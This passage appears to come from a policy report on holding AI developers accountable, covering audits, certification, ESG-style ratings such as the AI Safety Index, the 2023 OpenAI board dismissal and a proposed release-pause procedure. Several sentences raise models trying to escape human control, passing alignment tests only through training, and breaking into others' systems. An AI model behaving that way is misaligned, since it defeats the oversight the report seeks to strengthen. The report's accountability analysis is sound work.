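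Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI still decides whether Transluce gets a second, deeper one. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

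The last point seems the strongest. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. The first point is also a fair warning, although METR has published findings that Anthropic would surely have preferred not to see published. An investor could ask for a fixed-term access agreement that requires the company to explain publicly if it ends the agreement early.

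### Certificates that customers ask for

Many customers and some insurers ask suppliers for a certificate, whereas few customers will read an audit by METR. The best-known certificate for AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation has to assess its risks, consider who might be affected, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does these things, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns for a shorter check each year.

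The certifier checks how a company manages safety, not whether its model is safe. Suppose a certifier visits Tarn Labs and finds a written policy on filters, a named manager, minutes from each monthly review and a record showing that Tarn followed up every fault it found. Tarn passes, and deserves to, even though its reviews never covered the unfiltered contractor platform, because nobody at Tarn knew about it.

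Similarly, Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, four months before the long lapse in its contractors' filters began. The certifier didn't necessarily make a mistake, since a company can have sensible procedures and still miss a serious fault. But good procedures should make the company more likely to find the fault eventually and fix it properly.

The newer AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that arranges insurance for AI, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy and accountability. It requires technical tests of the agent at least quarterly, as well as a review of procedures. A customer learns, for example, whether the agent resisted a defined set of attacks or gave out data it shouldn't have.

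Such a certificate is more useful to a company buying a customer service agent than to an investor in the developer of the underlying model. The tests cover one product in its ordinary uses and show little about whether the model could help make a weapon or would behave differently inside the developer's own systems. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit of a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it runs on.

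Anyone who receives a certificate should check what it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation and specified activities, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers a product. A developer that offers either one when asked whether its newest model is safe has not answered the question.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and ticked boxes

Developers object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or instructions for misuse. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to try to break into their systems. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider should see, although someone would then have to check that system.

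These measures protect the company's secrets but leave the public relying on the auditor's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards that way, because other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. This argument is convincing for evidence about weapons but weaker for evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research, where secrecy mainly protects Anthropic's lead over competitors and the public has a strong interest in knowing.

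The shortage of experts is a stronger objection. METR has agreed to examine both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the people who could replace it often work for the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest forming consortia of small organisations, accrediting auditors by specialty, and automating routine tests. Legal protection for good-faith safety research would also help. Accenture can hire quickly, but Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warns, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For the next few years, auditing a few developers thoroughly is probably better than auditing many badly.

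If auditing stays voluntary, the most careful developers will pay for audits while others make the same claims without them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially in health and defence.

The last objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. A company learns which documents the auditor wants, produces them and carries on as before. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. They would also have someone check the quality of the audits. Gujarat's experience supports such checks, since its auditors had filled in every form for years and the false readings were discovered only when somebody measured again.

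Cotra has a more basic doubt, that auditors may not yet have anything to check. Developers rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good result on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by requiring the developer to state its safety claims first and building the whole assessment around trying to verify or falsify them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will show how well this works. If Apollo can't settle one of the pilot's four claims in four months with six people inside the company, investors will at least know that OpenAI can't prove that claim to them either.

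## Comparing companies: what ESG reporting and ratings teach

An audit examines one developer at a time, but investors choosing between developers and customers choosing between suppliers also have to compare them. ESG reporting is the largest attempt so far to make companies comparable on something other than money. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that by 2020 more than 3,000 investors, with over $100 trillion between them, had promised to use ESG information in their decisions. The results have been mixed, and AI safety reporting could easily repeat the failures.

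### From voluntary reports to standards

In early ESG reports, companies chose what to write about. A chemical company could describe the trees it had planted and leave out its spills. In 2000, the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) published its first guidelines, which gave companies a common list of topics. The list was long because GRI wrote for everyone a company might affect. Two companies could follow it and still report on quite different things.

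The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in 2011, wrote its standards for investors instead. It worked out which topics were likely to affect profits in each industry and specified how to measure them. By 2018 it had standards for 77 industries, most covering only a few topics. For example, a mining company reports on its waste dams, and a software company on data privacy.

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international body of financial regulators set up in 2015, added scenario analysis. A company describes how its business would fare in several possible futures, including one where governments limit global warming to 2°C or less. A steelmaker might work out its profit if it had to pay $100 for each tonne of carbon it emits. It doesn't need to know how likely that price is, which makes the method attractive for AI, where nobody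 can give a reliable probability of catastrophe.

By then companies faced several overlapping standards. In 2021 the foundation behind the international accounting standards created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The ISSB took over SASB's standards and, in 2023, issued two standards of its own that incorporate the TCFD's recommendations. Companies that follow these two standards publish the information alongside their accounts. Each country decides whether to make the standards compulsory.

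The European Union went further with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since January 2023. It requires double materiality, which means companies must report harm to others as well as to themselves. It also requires limited assurance, in which an auditor says only that it found nothing to suggest the report was wrong. Auditors do more work on financial accounts and give a stronger opinion.

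| Standard | Main readers | What it fixed | Closest it comes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRI | Anyone the company affects | A common list of topics | Cases in which products broke health and safety rules or voluntary codes |
| SASB | Investors | A short list of topics for each industry | For software companies, data security, privacy and service outages |
| TCFD | Investors, lenders and insurers | Scenario analysis; who on the board is responsible | Nothing directly, since it covers climate |
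| ISSB | Investors and lenders | One international baseline, published with the accounts | A general duty to report sustainability risks that could affect the company's prospects |
| EU directive | Investors and the public | Double materiality; compulsory assurance | The personal safety of consumers and other users |

None of these standards appears to measure what harm a model could do, how well its filters work or whether it might escape its developer's control. A developer could comply fully with SASB's software standard by reporting its data centres' electricity and water use, privacy practices, security breaches and outages, without telling investors whether its newest model could help someone make a weapon. The general duties in the ISSB and EU standards could cover that danger, but each developer would then choose its own measures, so investors couldn't compare the results.

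### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The EU's original directive would have applied to about 50,000 companies, and its detailed standards contained more than 1,000 data points. Companies complained about the cost, and governments worried about competition from the United States and China. In 2025 the EU postponed reporting for most companies that had not yet started. In December 2025 its lawmakers agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which removed the large majority of those originally covered. They kept double materiality but dropped the planned standards for individual industries and the planned move to a stronger level of assurance. The EU's technical advisers proposed cutting the required data points by about 60%.

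In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it in court a year later. Companies have never had to follow it. California passed its own climate reporting laws in 2023, and business groups have been fighting them in court since. Meanwhile, Australia began requiring climate reports based on the ISSB standards in 2025, and Japan is phasing in similar rules for its largest listed companies.

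Part of the retreat was political, and a safety standard could meet the same opposition. But the EU's standards were also easy to attack because they required companies to report so much at once, before anyone could show that readers used most of it.

### Whether reporting pays, and whether it changes behaviour

Supporters of ESG reporting often say that it helps investors make money. The best-known evidence is *Corporate Sustainability: First Evidence on Materiality* (2016), by Khan, Serafeim and Yoon. They studied ratings of more than 2,000 US companies from 1991 to 2013, using SASB's industry lists to separate the topics that were financially material for each company from those that were not. Companies with good ratings on material topics later earned higher share returns than companies with poor ratings on them. Good ratings on the other topics made no significant difference. Companies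 that did well on material topics and badly on the rest had the highest returns, roughly 5% a year more than the usual measures of risk would explain.

The result looks weaker now. In *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality*, Berchicci and King (2022) reran the analysis with many other reasonable statistical choices and concluded that the original finding was probably an artefact of the choices made in the first study. SASB also started work near the end of the period studied, so the people choosing the topics could have known which ones had already cost companies money. And all the ratings came from KLD, one of the two agencies that Berg and colleagues found agreed least with the others.

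SASB's short lists may still be a good idea because they save readers time. But anyone promoting AI safety reports shouldn't promise investors that safer developers will earn higher returns.

There is better evidence that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. Since 2010, US law has required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law only put them where investors would look. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. Some owners may have hidden injuries, but government inspectors issue the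 citations, so underreporting can't explain the whole improvement.

That study is probably the most useful ESG research for AI developers. It suggests that moving an incident log from a company's safety page into its annual report could change how managers behave, even if the log contains nothing new. Mines had advantages, though, including inspectors and long-settled definitions of an injury and a violation.

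Research on pollution supports the same conclusion. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that after Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, without a significant loss of profit margin. In 2008, China began requiring some listed companies to report on social responsibility. *The Effect of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Firm Profitability and Social Externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) found that those companies became less profitable, while the cities with the most of them had less industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide, so shareholders paid for part of a benefit that went to other people.

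These improvements are around a tenth. That is worthwhile for emissions or injuries because these harms add up, but cutting the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth would leave about nine-tenths of it. Reporting is therefore a poor substitute for rules on what developers may do, even if it works as well for AI as it did for mines.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

Few investors read hundreds of ESG reports, so most rely on agencies that turn the reports into ratings. These agencies often disagree. Berg and colleagues compared six leading agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. At that average, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54²). Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation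 of 0.99.

Credit rating agencies have an easier job than ESG agencies because they all estimate the chance of default, and they work from standardised accounts. ESG agencies have to decide what good performance means before they can measure it.

Suppose two agencies rate Tarn Labs, the invented developer. They could disagree over scope, if one counts Tarn's lobbying against safety laws and the other ignores it. They could disagree over measurement, if one judges Tarn's filters by how many attacks succeed and the other by whether Tarn pays bug bounties. Or they could agree on all the facts and disagree over weight, if one cares more about filters and the other about protection against theft.

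To find out which kind of disagreement mattered most, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much each agency's rating depended on each category. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Making all the agencies use the same weights would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement. The results for 2017, without KLD, were similar.

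They also found a halo effect, in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Analysts who admire a company may interpret ambiguous evidence in its favor, although the way agencies divide up the work could also produce the pattern. Raters of AI developers run the same risk when a developer is known for taking safety seriously or for mocking it.

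Disagreement among rating agencies also weakens the pressure on companies to improve. Spending money on a problem may raise a company's score with one agency but not another, so managers are tempted to pick one agency and follow its checklist.

### How the AI Safety Index is built

The best-known rating of AI developers is the AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition came out in July. The Future of Life Institute publishes it to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Because that is a campaigning goal, investors should read the index as the judgment of informed critics.

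The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, mostly from public documents and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall score.

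| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
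| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

The scale gives 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, and so on down to 0 for an F. The letters make some small differences look large. OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+. The institute's report gives it a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

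Averaging the domains equally is itself a choice of weights. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten, but each domain counts for a sixth of the score. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would count for 4.2% of the total and each information-sharing indicator for 1.7%. But reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, which let them use their expertise but also means that nobody outside can tell how much a company's whistleblowing policy, for example, contributed to its grade.

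The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. If three reviewers give a company an A, a C and an F, the average is a C, the same as if all three had given it a C. An investor would want to know which happened. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

Some indicators measure a company's willingness to cooperate or agree with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A careful developer might reasonably refuse to sign. These are only two of 37 indicators, but answering the survey also gave companies a chance to supply evidence for the others. The four companies that did not answer ranked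 in the bottom four, possibly because they had little to report or because the reviewers had little evidence to assess.

A more basic weakness in the evidence, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges, is that the institute can't verify what companies say. It also leaves out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely disclose it. The benchmark results in the "current harms" domain miss much of the harm that people experience. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

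Overall scores can also hide the change that matters most to a particular reader. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 a year later. Between the two scores, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers during that year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, an investor who followed only the total would have concluded that little had changed.

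### One ranking under two sets of weights

A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients might care mainly about the harm that AI products already do to their users. Suppose it gives the "current harms" domain half the weight and each of the other five a tenth. Using the published letters, Meta's scores under equal weights and under the hospital's weights are:

Equal weights: (1.3 + 0.7 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) / 6 = 1.05

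Hospital's weights: (0.5 × 0.7) + 0.1 × (1.3 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) = 0.91

The same calculation for all nine companies gives this ranking:

| Company | Equal weights | Rank | Half on current harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 1 | 2.61 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 2.06 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 3 | 1.97 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 4 | 0.91 | 6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 5 | 1.09 | 4 |
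| Z.ai | 0.57 | 6 | 1.02 | 5 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 7 | 0.27 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 8 | 0.42 | 7 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 9 | 0.07 | 9 |

Meta falls from fourth to sixth, behind two Chinese companies that have not published a safety framework. The reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, and Alibaba's models did better than expected on benchmarks. A reader's concerns therefore determine whether Meta looks clearly better or slightly worse than Alibaba.

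The scores in the table are lower than the institute's because letter grades round scores down. Rounding also swaps Alibaba and Z.ai, which were only 0.01 apart, but it doesn't explain Meta's fall. The published totals limit how far the unrounded scores can differ from the letter grades. Even if Meta's unrounded score for current harms was as high as its letter allows and the Chinese companies' scores were as low as theirs allow, both would still finish narrowly ahead of Meta. The swap between xAI and DeepSeek is less certain.

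The order of the top three is much more stable. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so no set of weights can reverse the order of the scores based on those grades. A reader can rely on that order as a summary of the reviewers' opinions, but should be careful about the middle of the table.

This example is consistent with the finding that weights explain only 6% of disagreement among ESG agencies. That figure describes the weights the agencies actually used, for hundreds of companies. The hospital's weights are deliberately lopsided, and only a few companies with similar totals change places.

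### Two other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates only what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%, so developers could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

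The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, along with the passages they relied on. A reader who thinks a score is unfair can look up the passage and dispute the score, which nobody can do with the AI Safety Index's confidential grades. The researchers also gave lower marks to commitments worded "may consider" than to those worded "will". That is largely why Meta, at 21%, scored just above Google DeepMind, at 20%, although broader ratings put Google well ahead. Google publishes more safety research, but its framework leaves the company more discretion.

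The ratings also cover only promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. The ratings show whether a company has set a threshold, but not whether the threshold is sensible. The Anthropic framework the researchers scored predates the company's retreat on pausing. SaferAI also helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The researchers disclose this, but an investor should give that score less weight.

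*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is narrower still, measuring only whether companies disclose information. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as the amount of computing used for training and whether outsiders tested the model before release. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14 each. IBM's score shows that it discloses a lot, but not whether its models are safer or more dangerous than Anthropic's.

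The narrow questions make the index more reliable. Two people scored every company on every indicator, and their first answers matched 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average. That probably made the scores more accurate, but it also rewarded companies with staff to spare for responding.

The average had been 58 the year before. Some companies had become far more secretive since then, but the two averages aren't comparable because Wan and colleagues also rewrote most of the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new.

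| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI study, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

All three ratings put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five. Across the eight companies that both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index cover, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.8, higher than for any pair of ESG agencies. With so few companies, the high correlation could easily be luck. The ratings also share evidence, since the Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators in its section on frameworks and all three depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. A developer with excellent security would therefore score badly on all three if it published little about it, and a developer that made convincing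 false claims could score well.

The domain grades and written reasons are therefore more useful to an investor than the total scores. A customer worried about misuse could start with the Safety Index's comments on risk assessment, read SaferAI's reasons for its rating of the company's commitments, and check the transparency index for what the company doesn't disclose.

### What to borrow from ESG, and what to avoid

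A standard for AI safety could begin with a short list of topics for each kind of business, as SASB did. A frontier developer would report on dangerous capabilities, filters, and the theft and control of its models. A cloud partner might report only on security and on how much of its revenue depends on one developer, while a bank that uses a chatbot would not need to report on any of these topics.

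Whoever writes the standard should spend most of their effort defining measurements, because ESG agencies disagreed most about measurement. For attacks on filters, the definition would have to specify the kind of attack, the attackers' time and skill, and how to count refusals of harmless requests. It would need regular revision, because attacks change faster than carbon accounting does.

Scenario analysis would also carry over well. Every developer could answer the same few questions, such as what would happen if a government ordered its best-selling model off the market for 90 days, or if a thief published that model online. Each answer would give the cost to the company, the likely harm to others and the preparations already made. The first scenario is realistic, since the US government suspended Fable 5 in June. Developers would have some incentive to choose optimistic assumptions, so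 an auditor should check the assumptions too.

The EU's experience suggests that reporting should not start with a thousand data points. Ten well-defined, audited figures would probably survive a change of government better than a hundred pages of policy descriptions. A developer should publish them in its annual report, alongside the accounts, because the mining study suggests that it matters where figures appear.

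A size test should start with computing power rather than the number of employees. A developer with 300 staff could train a model as dangerous as one from a company with 5,000, yet the smaller developer would fall outside the EU's revised directive. California and the EU already use computing power in their AI laws, though more efficient training methods will slowly make any fixed limit too high.

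Regulators should also avoid creating a single official safety grade. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would make an imperfect measure permanent, give companies a fixed target to manipulate and discourage research into better measures. The same argument applies to AI, where the measures are newer and worse, but it doesn't apply to the facts on which a grade is based. Accounting standards set how companies calculate profit and leave analysts free to disagree about what the shares are worth. A safety standard could likewise set how developers count successful attacks and leave each hospital or insurer to decide how much those attacks matter.

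## Telling investors and partners that something is wrong

Ratings and risk reports come too late for a director who learns on Thursday that Monday's release should not go ahead. The director has a few days to convince colleagues, staff, investors and partners, often with evidence most of them can't see. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and convinced almost nobody that the decision was right.

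### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its directors had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 16 November, four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Altman: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

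The next day, OpenAI (2023) said in a public announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no example. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, who lost the chairmanship in the same announcement, resigned within hours.

Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, had almost no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sided with Altman and offered to hire every OpenAI employee. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some considered suing the board. On Sunday the directors said in another statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision of the company, but they again gave no example. They also replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back.

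More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the previous directors had described their reasons accurately. They dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. The firm also found that they had rushed the decision. They did not conduct a full inquiry, tell key partners in advance or give Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board had the right to dismiss Altman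 but that his conduct did not require it.

### What the directors knew and did not say

More of the evidence came out in 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but it did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" (Newsday, 2026), but witnesses gave examples. Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

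Murati's example helps explain how the dismissal could concern safety even though WilmerHale found no concern about a product. Directors who think a model is harmless can still conclude that they can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about reviews. The Piedmont Exedra reports a similar opinion from David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify. He said that if a skipped review and a false statement about it were proven, a board could not accept them, even if the model turned out to be safe.

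The directors had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear", and that he sent it through a disappearing link because he feared leaks. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, so publishing them would probably have exposed her as a source. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a text in which Murati refused to put her name to what was apparently the board's Sunday statement. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had influenced the decision.

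Parts of the memo were also weak. Sutskever admitted he had not checked several of Murati's second-hand claims with the people involved. He had thought he knew what happened with the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and later realised he didn't. If the board had published that example and it had turned out to be wrong, the board's position would have been even worse.

### Would a better explanation have worked?

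The directors could have explained much more without exposing anyone. WilmerHale's list of what the dismissal was not about would have made a useful first-day statement. Microsoft and OpenAI's customers needed to know whether the accounts were false or a product was dangerous, and the board could have told them it was acting on neither concern instead of leaving outsiders to guess. Even Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

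But a full explanation would not have given the board more power. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft was ready to pay them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. More details about Altman's conduct would not have eased that fear.

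Some people also knew much of the evidence and still disagreed with the decision. Murati had supplied a good part of it, but she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. It is reasonable to believe both that a chief executive has misled people and that firing him over a weekend is the wrong remedy.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that the directors put investors at risk and achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while safety-minded directors and researchers left (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He describes the outcome fairly, but his argument seems stronger against acting unprepared than against acting at all.

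### How finance handles bad news

A listed company in financial trouble has a standard way to announce it. If there is substantial doubt that it can pay its debts over roughly the next year, its accounts must include a going-concern warning. Many companies that issue this warning survive, but the phrase has a settled meaning, so a lender who reads it knows which questions to ask.

US-listed companies report sudden events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Several kinds of 8-K would adapt well to AI safety.

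| Bad news in finance | What the company must tell investors | What it could look like for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern warning | There is substantial doubt that it can meet its obligations | "There is substantial doubt that our safeguards will be adequate for the models we expect to run in the next 12 months." |
| Past accounts are unreliable | Which accounts, and the facts behind the decision | "Do not rely on the biology section of our February risk report." |
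| The auditor leaves | Whether it resigned or the company dismissed it, and any recent disagreements | The same facts when an outside evaluator or the head of safety leaves |
| Material cyber incident | Its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company | The same facts about a serious failure of safeguards or loss of control over a model |

A company can announce that its past accounts are unreliable before it has worked out the right figures. A similar notice would have helped readers of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic's filters had been off for contractors until April, but the company did not raise the report's rating of biological risk until August. In April, it could have told partners in one sentence to stop relying on the old rating while it searched its records.

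When an auditor leaves, the company must also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and file the letter publicly. Similarly, if a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and its executives know this, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director sends about it. So a director who resigns from a listed AI developer over an unsafe release can already tell every investor why. The rule doesn't yet cover OpenAI, whose shares the public can't buy. It also doesn't help a head of safety who resigns. Companies must announce when certain top executives leave, but they don't have to say why.

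The SEC's cyber rule, adopted in July 2023, requires a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of discovering it. The company has to decide "without unreasonable delay", but a slow investigation can still take weeks. The company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can allow a delay for national security or public safety. Both exceptions would suit AI incidents.

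The rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so it probably would not require a developer to report that its model had broken into someone else's systems. California's incident reports go to officials rather than investors. A safety version of the rule should cover what a developer's models do to others and give the developer a fixed time, perhaps ten days from discovery, to decide whether an incident is material.

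### An alarm procedure to agree in advance

These notices tell investors that something has happened, but they don't settle whether a release should stop. A developer can agree on a procedure for that with its board and main partners before anyone needs it. Tarn Labs, the invented developer, might adopt this one:

1. **Triggers.** Any director, the head of safety or the outside evaluator can raise the alarm by stating in writing that a model has crossed a threshold, that a required review did not happen, or that someone misled the board about safety. The release then stops for ten days.
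2. **Written evidence.** Within 24 hours, the person who raised the alarm sets out the claim, the evidence and what would refute it, separating what they saw from what others told them. The board's own lawyer keeps a copy that managers can't alter.
3. **A named outside expert.** Tarn has already chosen this person and signed a confidentiality agreement. The expert can read any document, interview anyone and keep sources' names from the board. After five days, the expert reports whether the claim is true, false or still unsettled.
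4. **A prepared statement.** Partners receive it on the day the alarm starts.
5. **A deadline.** By day ten, the board must release the model, change it or extend the pause, and record its reasons. If it can't decide, the pause continues.

Most of the statement can be ready months ahead:

> On 3 March a director of Tarn Labs began our safety alarm procedure over a concern that Tarn-5 may have missed a required test. We have paused Tarn-5's release. The concern does not involve our accounts or Tarn-4, which remains on sale. We know of no harm to any customer. An outside expert is examining the evidence and will report to our board by 8 March. We will tell you the board's decision by 13 March.

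Every sentence in the statement has to be true when Tarn sends it, so Tarn should delete any reassurance it can't support. If Tarn's shares trade publicly, it should publish the statement at the same time as it tells partners, because US rules restrict giving important news to selected shareholders first.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, adds that a company must be able to afford the pause, and proposes that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before each launch. Suppose Tarn expects Tarn-5 to bring in $100 million a month and has reserved $60 million a month of computing capacity for it. A 90-day delay would cost about $480 million. If Tarn has only $350 million to spare, its board will be under great pressure to release the model whatever the expert finds. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, and managers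 who bypass the rules to face consequences.

False alarms are the main cost of such a procedure. At the same rates, a ten-day pause costs Tarn about $53 million. If nine alarms in ten are false, Tarn pays for ten pauses, or about $530 million, for each real problem. That is far too much to spend to catch a minor fault, but it could be cheap if it prevents an accident that would destroy the company. The triggers should therefore cover only serious problems, and the expert should be able to end an obviously groundless pause early.

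### What it would have changed in November 2023

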